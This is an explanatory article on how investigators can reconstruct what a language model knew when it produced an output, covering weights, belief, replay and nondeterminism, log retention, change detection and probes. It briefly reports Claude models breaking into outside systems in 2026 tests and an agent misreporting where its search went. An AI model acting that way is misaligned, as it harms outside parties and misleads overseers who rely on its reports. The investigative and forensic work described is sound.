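# Reconstructing What a Language Model Knew When It Produced an Output

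## What it means to ask what a model knew

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) is. It writes answers, essays and code by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the text. Developers often keep training a model after its release or replace it with a new one, so the same name may refer to a different program a year later. Reconstructing what a model knew means establishing what information the program that produced a particular output held at the time, whether the output drew on that information, and which training data supplied it.

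After an incident such as the 2026 security tests, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems, investigators want to know whether the AI system had the information that should have stopped it. Copyright cases can depend on whether a passage came from a particular book. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu et al., 2025) lists tracing infringing text to its source among the field's purposes, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) adds compliance with privacy rules. Researchers who test models as forecasters worry that the training data already included the outcomes, since a correct election "prediction" is then not evidence that the model can forecast.

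### Weights, training and names

Language models are neural networks, made of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a weight is the strength of one such connection. A large model has billions of these numbers, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next unless somebody trains the model further. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text, and they change with every prompt.

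*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) follows the prompt "New Orleans is in" through a model. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer adjusts the lists and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The final list for the last token determines the prediction, in which "Louisiana" should be likely and "banana" unlikely. Whatever the model has stored about New Orleans is in its weights, and the activations carry the part it uses for this prompt.

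Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the model sees the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good replies to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour those that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Any of these stages can add a fact or change how readily the model produces one. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves at one point in training.

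*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to teach them to handle long documents. They trained two of the variants, Think and Instruct, further with fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. They released the intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. Even in this well-documented case, the name "Olmo 3" covers Base, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero models, each with its own weights.

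Commercial names are less precise. ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface and web access, and OpenAI can change any of these without changing the name. Programmers can also request a model called "chat-latest", which OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes as a pointer to the Instant model that ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company pointed this name to a new snapshot (a fixed version of a model) on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Anyone reading a log that records only "chat-latest" therefore also needs the date to tell which weights were running.

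Here, "the original model" means the exact weights that produced an output. "A later model" means any model that a developer makes from the original by further training or editing, or a successor that replaces it.

### Who is chancellor of Germany?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in June 2025 who the chancellor of Germany is, and it answers "Olaf Scholz". The answer is out of date, because the German parliament elected Friedrich Merz on 6 May 2025. Some months later, a newer model under the same product name answers "Friedrich Merz". Did the original model know of Merz?

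The question of what a model knew is too loose to answer until the investigator specifies a proposition. Merz had led the Christian Democrats since 2022 and won the federal election of February 2025, so a model with training data up to the autumn of 2024 would have plenty of information about Merz but none about his chancellorship. Once the proposition is fixed as "Merz is chancellor", the investigator can ask whether the weights contained that information (state), whether the model used it to produce the output (use), and which data it came from (origin).

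Notation from Pang and colleagues helps to keep these apart. They write the probability of an output as

P(y | x, E, M, T, θ)

where y is the output, x the prompt, E any outside material such as retrieved web pages, M the model, T the training data and θ the weights that training on T produced. State is a matter of θ. Use is a matter of how θ, x and E together led to y. Origin concerns the step from T to θ. Leaving aside documents that the system looks up again while answering, the training data can reach the output only through the weights, so an investigator can in principle settle state and use without ever seeing the data.

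Answering one of the three questions does not answer the others. Suppose the original model's training data ran to the middle of May 2025 and included a few hundred articles on Merz's election, but vastly more that call Scholz chancellor. The model might answer "Scholz" when asked directly who the chancellor is, but "Merz" when given the opening lines of a news report from 6 May that stop just before the new chancellor's name. The weights would then contain the fact, but the model would not have used it in its June answer.

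Gaps of this kind are common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the original text up to the missing name, supplied the name in more than half of its gradable responses on at least one of two tasks. They counted it as known only if the model met the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, which varied the wording and asked in both directions (what did this person do, and who did this). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without first writing out reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts yet ranked it above every wrong candidate.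 Calderon and colleagues chose facts that do not change over time. The chancellor question is probably harder, because the old answer was true for years and appears often in the training text.

Conversely, the later model may answer "Merz" because the product searched the web, or because hidden instructions from the operator list current heads of government. In either case, its weights could contain as little information about the election as the original model's.

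The fact's origin might be a wire report, an encyclopedia page or a fine-tuning example that an employee wrote. Finding such a document in the training data shows that the model had the opportunity to learn the fact, but not that training left a usable trace of it. There may be no such document. A model with data up to March 2025 could work out from the election result that Merz was the likely next chancellor, and Calderon and colleagues find that models correctly answer questions about some facts by reasoning, without having encoded those facts. Deng and colleagues define data attribution broadly, as measuring how much each item of training data influenced a chosen behaviour of the model. The behaviour can be a mistake, so we can also ask which data produced the answer "Scholz".

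### Stored, supplied, believed, stated

Everyday talk about what a model "knew" conflates the contents of its weights with at least three other things: the information in the prompt, what the model takes to be true during a conversation based on its weights and the prompt, and what it writes. Suppose the weights contain only Scholz as Germany's chancellor, and the operator's instructions mention that Merz took office in May. The model may treat Merz as chancellor throughout the conversation, but this leaves its weights unchanged. If a user later in the conversation asks for a short story set in 2023, the model will write "Chancellor Scholz" while still taking Merz to be the current chancellor.

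For the purposes of reconstruction, a model knows something if its weights contain information it can use to answer correctly under some reasonable way of asking. This standard is lenient, and a stricter one would change what counts as known. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five definitions from philosophy to language models. It points out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but a reworded version with Hamburg. Under the strictest of the five definitions, knowing something requires believing everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. A model that sometimes names Merz as Germany's chancellor and sometimes Scholz would pass the lenient test for "Merz is chancellor" but fail the strict one.

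Belief here means what a model takes to be true in a given context, as its statements, internal states and actions together indicate. That context can be as narrow as a single run. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer, and its wording is partly random. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case five separate times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written. Two runs of the same weights on the same prompt can thus end up with different beliefs. Chalmers reaches a similar philosophical conclusion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that a user talks to an entity bound to one conversation's memory and that this entity is what has "quasi-beliefs". An investigator's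 claim about belief should therefore name the run as well as the weights.

### What would make an internal state a belief

We can learn what a person believes by offering them a bet and seeing which side they take. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works on a language model, which cannot collect the winnings and may not care about them. They propose looking inside the model instead, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. Because a probe will nearly always find something, they set four conditions, each a matter of degree, that a state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like.

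- *Accuracy.* On settled questions where the model ought to be right, the reading should mostly come out true. The reason for crediting a model with beliefs is partly to explain its successes, and false ones would not do that. Errors such as "Scholz" in June 2025 come later, once the method works on easy cases.
- *Coherence.* A high reading for "Merz is chancellor" should go with a low one for "Merz is not chancellor", and rewording should make no difference. In earlier work Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that had scored above 80% on common facts and added negated sentences. Accuracy fell to 40–60%.
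- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the state should work for politicians, cities and numbers. They concede that the evidence so far leans slightly against this.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the state when it produces text. If an experimenter flips the state from true to false, the answers should change to match.

Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition has the same name as the second of the three questions above, but it is weaker. It concerns how a kind of state generally works in a model, whereas an investigator wants to know about one particular output. They also choose not to require that beliefs stay stable while training changes the weights, and nothing in their account would let anyone infer the original model's beliefs from a later model.

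A rival approach relies only on behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. Smolin and Wilder tested this by giving models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments). They then checked whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. For highly capable models, the prediction ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking the best models directly for a probability gave over 90% of the full method's predictive power, which is encouraging for anyone who can still question the original model. However,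 the experiments covered only one-off decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and weak models did much worse.

### The case against

Some philosophers think "knew" is the wrong word to use of a language model. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that the bare model only calculates which words are likely to follow which. Calculating that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not amount to knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia doesn't believe its entries. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and argues that if models have implicit beliefs at all, these are about statistical patterns among tokens, not about the world.

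Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this argument confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce. The reply seems right, but it shows only that being trained to predict words doesn't rule out having beliefs, and leaves open whether any given model has them. Shanahan (2024) has since narrowed the claim too, explaining in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the point was about when the word "belief" is apt, and that it becomes more apt as systems gain sight, tools and the ability to go and check.

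Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) also raise a more empirical doubt. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, they tried to talk models out of basic facts without offering any evidence against them. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that the two were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models held out longer, but the team still found conversations that worked for the facts it tested. The researchers conclude that these commitments are not "core" beliefs of the kind people protect, and leave open whether models believe anything. An investigator should at least be wary of a statement from late in a long, one-sided conversation, since it may be weak evidence of what the weights contain.

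Researchers can do much of the reconstruction without settling the dispute. A sceptic can ask about state, use and origin just as they could ask whether, in June 2025, an encyclopedia had an entry on Merz's election. The dispute matters more when a model is accused of deception, because to deceive is to mislead knowingly.

### What the investigator has to work with

How far anyone gets depends mostly on what survives. Five situations cover most cases.

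1. **The original weights and a full record of the run.** The record includes the prompt, any hidden instructions and retrieved pages, and the settings. The investigator can ask about the chancellor again, reword the question, take the hidden instructions away and read the activations. State and use both become open to experiment. Origin still calls for the training data.
2. **Only nearby checkpoints.** If a copy from before the original gives no sign of Merz's election and a copy from after it does, the model picked up the fact somewhere in between. Which side of that moment the original falls on remains a matter of inference.
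3. **A later model and the training data.** With dates on the data, the investigator can see what the original had the chance to learn. Absence is the stronger finding. If nothing in the data postdates April 2025, the original cannot have read that Merz had taken office, though it might have guessed. The presence of a report proves much less.
4. **A later model alone.** Its "Merz" may come entirely from training after June 2025. Asking it what its predecessor knew produces new text from new weights, which is not testimony.
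5. **The output text alone.** "Olaf Scholz" is what one would expect from a model that had never met the news. It is equally what one would expect from a model that had stored the news and failed to recall it, or from one whose instructions said that the year was 2024.

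## Saving and re-running the original model

An investigator who has the exact weights and a full record of the run can attempt a replay, which means putting the June 2025 question to the original model again and checking whether it still answers "Olaf Scholz". The weights alone are not enough, because the reply also depends on everything the server fed into the model and on how the server turned the model's numerical output into words.

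### What a replay needs

| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, at the numerical precision used | Providers often round weights to fewer digits to save memory (quantization). A rounded copy is a slightly different model. |
| Tokenizer, the program that cuts text into numbered tokens | The model receives different input, or its output turns into different words. |
| System prompt, the operator's hidden instructions | The investigator can't tell what the weights contained from what the operator supplied. |
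| Conversation so far | Earlier turns may have changed what the model took to be true. |
| Retrieved documents | A new web search returns today's pages. |
| Tool results | Calling a tool again may give a new result, or repeat a payment. |
| Sampling settings | Answers come up at different rates, and some become impossible. |
| Random state | The investigator can draw new answers but can't repeat the original draw. |
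| Serving software and hardware | Rounding changes, and bugs of the time disappear. |

Some of these gaps are easy to overlook. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored commercial models through their APIs. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the words attached to them changed, probably because the provider had altered the tokenizer. They also recount three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X, a change that would not show up in a log containing only the model's name.

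Bugs in the serving software can matter as much. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a fault that for weeks kept Anthropic's servers from picking the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Running the same weights on repaired software would probably not reproduce those replies.

Agents, models that work through a task by calling tools, can also misreport their own runs. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) mention an agent that reported a search in the region "Montreal" when its request had gone to "Ashburn". They propose that separate programs log the tool calls in files the agent cannot change.

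The weights are the only item that nothing else can replace. Someone who lacks the system prompt, for example, can at least try several plausible ones and see how much the answer changes.

### Why the same weights can give different text

Much of the variation is deliberate. For each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The server converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If z_i is the score of token i and T a setting called temperature, the probability is

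P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. At temperature 0, the server takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

In practice, re-running a model on the same prompt often produces different text, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model, asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

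The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions and large numbers as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. The order of a sum then changes its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

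(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Language models often run at 16 bits, which leaves even fewer digits, and each token takes an enormous number of additions.

The order of additions changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip that has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request. If that request is alone, the chip splits the work between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor has enough to do with whole requests, so it adds a, b, c and d one after another. The two results may differ in their last digits. Thinking Machines Lab found that the relevant calculations give identical results when the whole batch is identical, so the differences come from changes in the batch, although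 people often blame processors that finish in an unpredictable order.

So the reply to the chancellor question may have depended very slightly on other users' requests that arrived in the same fraction of a second and were processed in the same batch. Few logs contain enough information to reconstruct that batch. This hardly matters for a short answer where one token is much more likely than the others, because rounding can change the choice only when two tokens are almost tied. A long chain of thought contains many near-ties, and one different token early on can change the text that follows.

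### Deterministic inference and its price

Engineers can remove this source of variation by forcing the chip to add in the same order whatever the batch. This slows the model down, but estimates of how much vary widely and come from different models, chips and workloads, so they can't be combined into a single figure. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% with such methods. Their own system keeps the fast calculations and pads every batch to the same size while the model generates text, which raised throughput by 15–324% over the earlier approach. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about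 1.8% extra delay for its own system.

It is also unclear how deterministic the "deterministic" modes are. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) require that two requests with the same prompt and initial random state, run on the same model and installation, produce logits that match to the last bit at every position both reach. They tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. Three of the four passed every comparison on a Llama model, but all four failed some on a Gemma model, for instance when the server processed a long prompt in pieces or reused stored work from an earlier request. Their own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they give a computer-checked proof that scheduling and reuse of stored work leave its logits unchanged. The engine runs on a single chip and is slower than the ordinary modes of both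 programs. Its guarantee also no longer holds if the precision, the compiler or the hardware changes, which is why the checklist includes the whole serving stack.

Determinism helps an investigator only if the provider had it switched on when the model wrote the output. Switching it on afterwards gives a repeatable answer, but that answer may differ from the original output.

### Exact replay and replay in distribution

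An exact replay reproduces the recorded output token for token. A replay in distribution only has to produce each kind of answer as often, over many runs, as the original system would have.

The weaker kind of replay is often more useful for questions about knowledge. Suppose 200 replays of the chancellor question give "Scholz" 150 times and "Merz" 50 times. The model could then have given either answer when it produced the recorded "Scholz", and a single exact replay would not have shown this. Exact replay matters more when the dispute is about one particular run, such as whether somebody has altered the log.

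To re-run an agent, the investigator also has to restore the files, databases and random events around the model. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how this can fail unnoticed. The researchers took 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated test tasks for agents, and replaced the model with a fixed script. The simulated tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. The researchers saved each state and restored five copies of it. They checked that the copies were identical by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the saved data, and started each copy with the same random seed as the live run.

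The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the copies restarted that sequence when the live run had already used part of it. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, every state matched. The states also matched when the researchers rebuilt them by repeating all the recorded actions from the beginning.

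Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed a faulty replay. Checking the final result would not have helped, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the task always ended the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to publish a replay certificate, which gives the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a separate reference run under a fixed test procedure. Their experiment ran without a model, so it doesn't show how much such divergence would change a real agent's behaviour. But they also re-sent recorded requests, with the same seed, to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four comparisons matched. On servers they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but its result is consistent with the effects of batching.

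*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) combines the two kinds of replay. Canale and Soulis restore the simulated environment by repeating every recorded action and checking that each response matches byte for byte, then let the agent continue five times from the same point. After discarding failures that did not recur on fresh attempts, they had 143 runs. Of these, 40 were still too unstable to use, because a recorded failure succeeded on more than a fifth of the continuations or a recorded success on less than four fifths. A single recorded run can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent would usually have done. The same set-up allows resampling, in which the investigator edits the record before letting the model continue.

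### How likely was the recorded output?

Investigators can also test a recorded output against preserved weights without generating anything. They feed in the prompt followed by the output, and at each position read off the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. For an output y of n tokens and a prompt x, the probability of the whole is the product

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

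If "Olaf Scholz" consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.85. Scoring existing text this way is faster than generating it again, because the model can process all positions at once. It also gives the activations at every position, up to rounding, and an investigator doesn't need the random state to read them.

Long outputs always have tiny probabilities. If each token in a 500-token answer had a probability of 0.8, the whole answer would have a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁸. Investigators therefore usually measure cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, which is low when the text is likely. To judge whether a value is unusual, they can compare it with the values for fresh answers generated by the same weights from the same prompt at the recorded settings.

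A high probability shows that these weights would readily have written the text, but not that they did. A neighbouring checkpoint might give the text almost as high a probability, and so might any good model if the text is a plain sentence about a well-known fact. A low probability can mean that the weights are wrong, part of the prompt is missing or somebody has changed the record, although sampling does occasionally produce unlikely text. The location of the low values can help identify the cause. If "Merz" is very unlikely under the original weights but becomes likely once the investigator adds a retrieved news page, the page probably supplied the name.

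Tests based on likelihood can also fail. Karvonen and colleagues rounded a model's weights to 4 bits, then adjusted the temperature until the average likelihood of its output matched that of the unrounded model. The tests then performed close to chance. A stricter check is possible if the provider recorded the random seed. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and taking the largest total. With the seed, a verifier can regenerate those random numbers and determine which token the server should have picked. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had followed the specification, and 300 tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights almost without error. The check was less effective at detecting a small change in temperature when they pooled results from different chips for one of the Qwen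 models, though plain likelihood did detect that change.

A provider can make later checks easier by saving a compressed fingerprint of the activations during the run. Karvonen and colleagues used such fingerprints to detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the activations match the text, so a dishonest provider could produce the text by other means, run it through the right model and save the fingerprint from that run.

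### Who keeps the weights and the logs

All this requires that somebody kept the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not mention intermediate checkpoints, serving software or records of conversations, and it does not give outsiders access to the models. Anthropic still retires old models because the cost of offering them to the public grows roughly in line with their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Someone investigating an old Claude output would usually need the company's cooperation.

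Other developers may well keep their old weights too, but an investigator can't count on a private archive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that Anthropic's commitment went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. This is one commentator's impression from a year ago rather than a survey. Investigators are better placed with open-weight models, since anyone can download and store a copy. For Olmo 3, this includes the intermediate checkpoints.

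Logs are usually kept for less time. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to another firm, Garrigues, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

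Even then the Act will leave large gaps. An ordinary chatbot that answers a question about the German chancellor is not a high-risk system. For high-risk systems, the general logging article covers events that help to identify risks and monitor operation, but it doesn't list seeds, full prompts or weights. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. A log of the June 2025 answer kept only that long would have been gone by the end of December.

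### Has the model behind the interface changed?

An investigator without the weights may still have access to a model with the same name, but needs to check whether it is the same model. A dated version name helps but proves little by itself. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes two ways the name can be misleading. The provider may have substituted another model, or changed the configuration while still considering it the same model. Substitution is easier to detect. For example, LLMmap can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight specially written questions.

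Detecting smaller changes requires a more sensitive test. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the interface reports for the most likely tokens. These values vary between requests, so they repeat the query and average the values for each token. They then measure the difference between the averages from two periods. To check whether it could be due to chance, they repeatedly split all the readings into two random groups and count how often the difference between the groups is at least as large. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

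Hourly checks on 189 interfaces from ten providers over more than four months, designed to flag only large and abrupt shifts, found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability. None of the 19 OpenAI interfaces showed a suspected change. No provider confirmed a particular change, and the test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also works only on interfaces that report probabilities, and only 23% of those that could be reached through the marketplace OpenRouter did.

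When an interface returns only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts where two or more tokens are about equally likely to come next. A tiny change in the weights can then visibly shift how often each token appears. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), such prompts differ from model to model and may stop working after a change, so that paper uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model.

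If a test finds a change, a separate lineage test is needed to check whether the new model descends from the old one. All of these monitoring methods compare a model with its own earlier behaviour, so they can provide evidence about the model that answered "Olaf Scholz" only if somebody had started recording its behaviour by June 2025.

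## Testing whether the original model knew a fact

An investigator who has the original weights can question the model as often as they like. They will need to, because a single answer, whether the recorded "Olaf Scholz" or "Friedrich Merz", can't establish whether the model had information about Merz's election.

### Why one answer settles little

Any single answer depends partly on chance. If the model names Merz in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the name. Repeating the question helps, but a small number of runs can still mislead. The same model has about a 6% chance of naming Merz in a majority of eight runs.

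The form of the question also affects whether a model recalls a fact. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when questions followed the order of the source text and 74% when they reversed it. When the researchers offered the right answer alongside three wrong ones, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for nearly all of the 13 models, so failing a reversed question is weak evidence that the fact is missing. Testers can also easily underestimate how many obscure facts a model has encoded. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages but recalled only 63.3% of those. Rewording a question made no significant difference on average, though it may matter for a particular fact.

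A model can answer correctly by guessing or by inferring the answer from other facts, as when it infers from the February election result that Merz must be chancellor. Calderon and colleagues guarded against this by choosing facts that are hard to guess and by switching reasoning off when they tested whether a fact was encoded. With reasoning on, the reasoning models answered correctly for up to a fifth of the facts they had apparently not encoded. They may have worked out some of these, and the test may have failed to detect that others were encoded.

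### A test by questioning

For the chancellor example, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Fix the proposition: the German parliament elected Friedrich Merz chancellor on 6 May 2025. Remove web search, documents and instructions that could supply the answer, and switch off the chain of thought.
2. Ask directly in several wordings. Repeat each question many times, always in a fresh conversation.
3. Reverse the question, and ask about things that follow from the fact, such as the chancellor's party.
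4. Give the model the start of a news report like those it would have met in training, and stop before the name.
5. Ask for a detail that is hard to guess. Merz needed two ballots, which had not happened to any chancellor candidate since the war.
6. Put the same questions to a similar model whose training data ended before the vote. Its score shows how far guessing can get.

The counts in this table are invented. They give the number of correct answers in 20 runs.

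| Question | Correct answer | Original model | Similar model, data to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the chancellor of Germany? | Merz | 3 | 1 |
| Who heads the German government now? | Merz | 5 | 1 |
| What office does Friedrich Merz hold? | Chancellor | 7 | 1 |
| Which party does the German chancellor belong to? | CDU | 4 | 1 |
| News report of 6 May 2025, cut off before the winner's name | Merz | 19 | 17 |
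| How many ballots did parliament need to elect a chancellor in May 2025? | Two | 14 | 2 |

The original model completed the news report 19 times out of 20 but answered the first question correctly only three times. By the majority rule of Calderon and colleagues, it therefore encoded the fact but did not know it. However, the similar model, which had no information about the vote, completed the report almost as often. The report is therefore poor evidence in this case, although it would be good evidence for a fact nobody could guess.

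The answers about the number of ballots are stronger evidence. Anyone guessing would say "one", as the similar model usually did, but the original model answered "two" in 14 of 20 runs. Its weights therefore very probably contained information about the events of 6 May. By the lenient standard used here, the original model knew of the election, even though it would usually have answered "Scholz" to the ordinary question.

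Investigators can also score answers that the model did not give. *Inside-Out* pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and defines knowledge as the share of pairs that come out in the right order:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can be the probability that the model gives to the answer, or its probability of answering "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and got three of the eight pairs right by this score. It got five right when scored by its probability of answering "true".

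In the chancellor case, the comparison between Merz and Scholz matters far more than the others. A model that ranks Merz above Angela Merkel and Robert Habeck may only reflect the opinion polls, so the investigator should look at the Scholz comparison separately before averaging over pairs.

### Reading the activations with a probe

A probe may find information that questioning misses. The investigator picks one layer and one position in the text, such as the last token of a statement, and records the activations there. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can call x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

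score = w · x + b

The probe's weights w and the constant b are separate from the language model's weights, which stay fixed. The investigator collects statements known to be true or false, runs each through the model, and uses an ordinary statistical method (usually logistic regression) to find the values of w and b that best separate the two groups. A few hundred examples are often enough (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). For the chancellor question, the examples could be statements about who holds office in other countries. The investigator would then compare the scores for "The chancellor of Germany is Friedrich Merz" and "The chancellor of Germany is Olaf Scholz".

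Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They must measure it on statements the probe wasn't trained on. AUC describes a whole set of statements, so a probe with an AUC of 0.95 can still be wrong about a single one, such as the one about Merz.

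The main worry is that the probe has learned something other than what the model knows. Several controls help with this:

- *Random weights.* *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports an AUC of 1.0 for probes on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50–0.58 on the same network with random weights. The probes had therefore picked up something that training put there.
- *Text alone.* A classifier that sees only the words may do nearly as well. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests and compared them with such a classifier. On a test set where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15–0.20 higher. On another set the lead was 0.03–0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the requests that sounded harmful but were not.
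- *Missing information.* Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained probes to tell whether a conclusion follows from given premises. The AUC was 0.962 with the premises and still 0.817 without them, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.
- *New kinds of statement.* *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) documents truth probes that work on one task and fail on another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from early layers that were nearly perfect on plain statements got almost every negated one backwards. Probes from middle layers did much better.

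The failure on negation is a particular danger here because a probe trained on plain statements may respond to how strongly two terms are associated. Newspapers had called Merz a candidate for chancellor for months, so a model trained on no reports of the vote would still associate "Merz" with "chancellor". The investigator should at least test the probe on "Friedrich Merz is not the chancellor of Germany", and also run it on the similar model from the table.

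### Information the model holds but does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available in the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing in general does not show whether that information causes anything.

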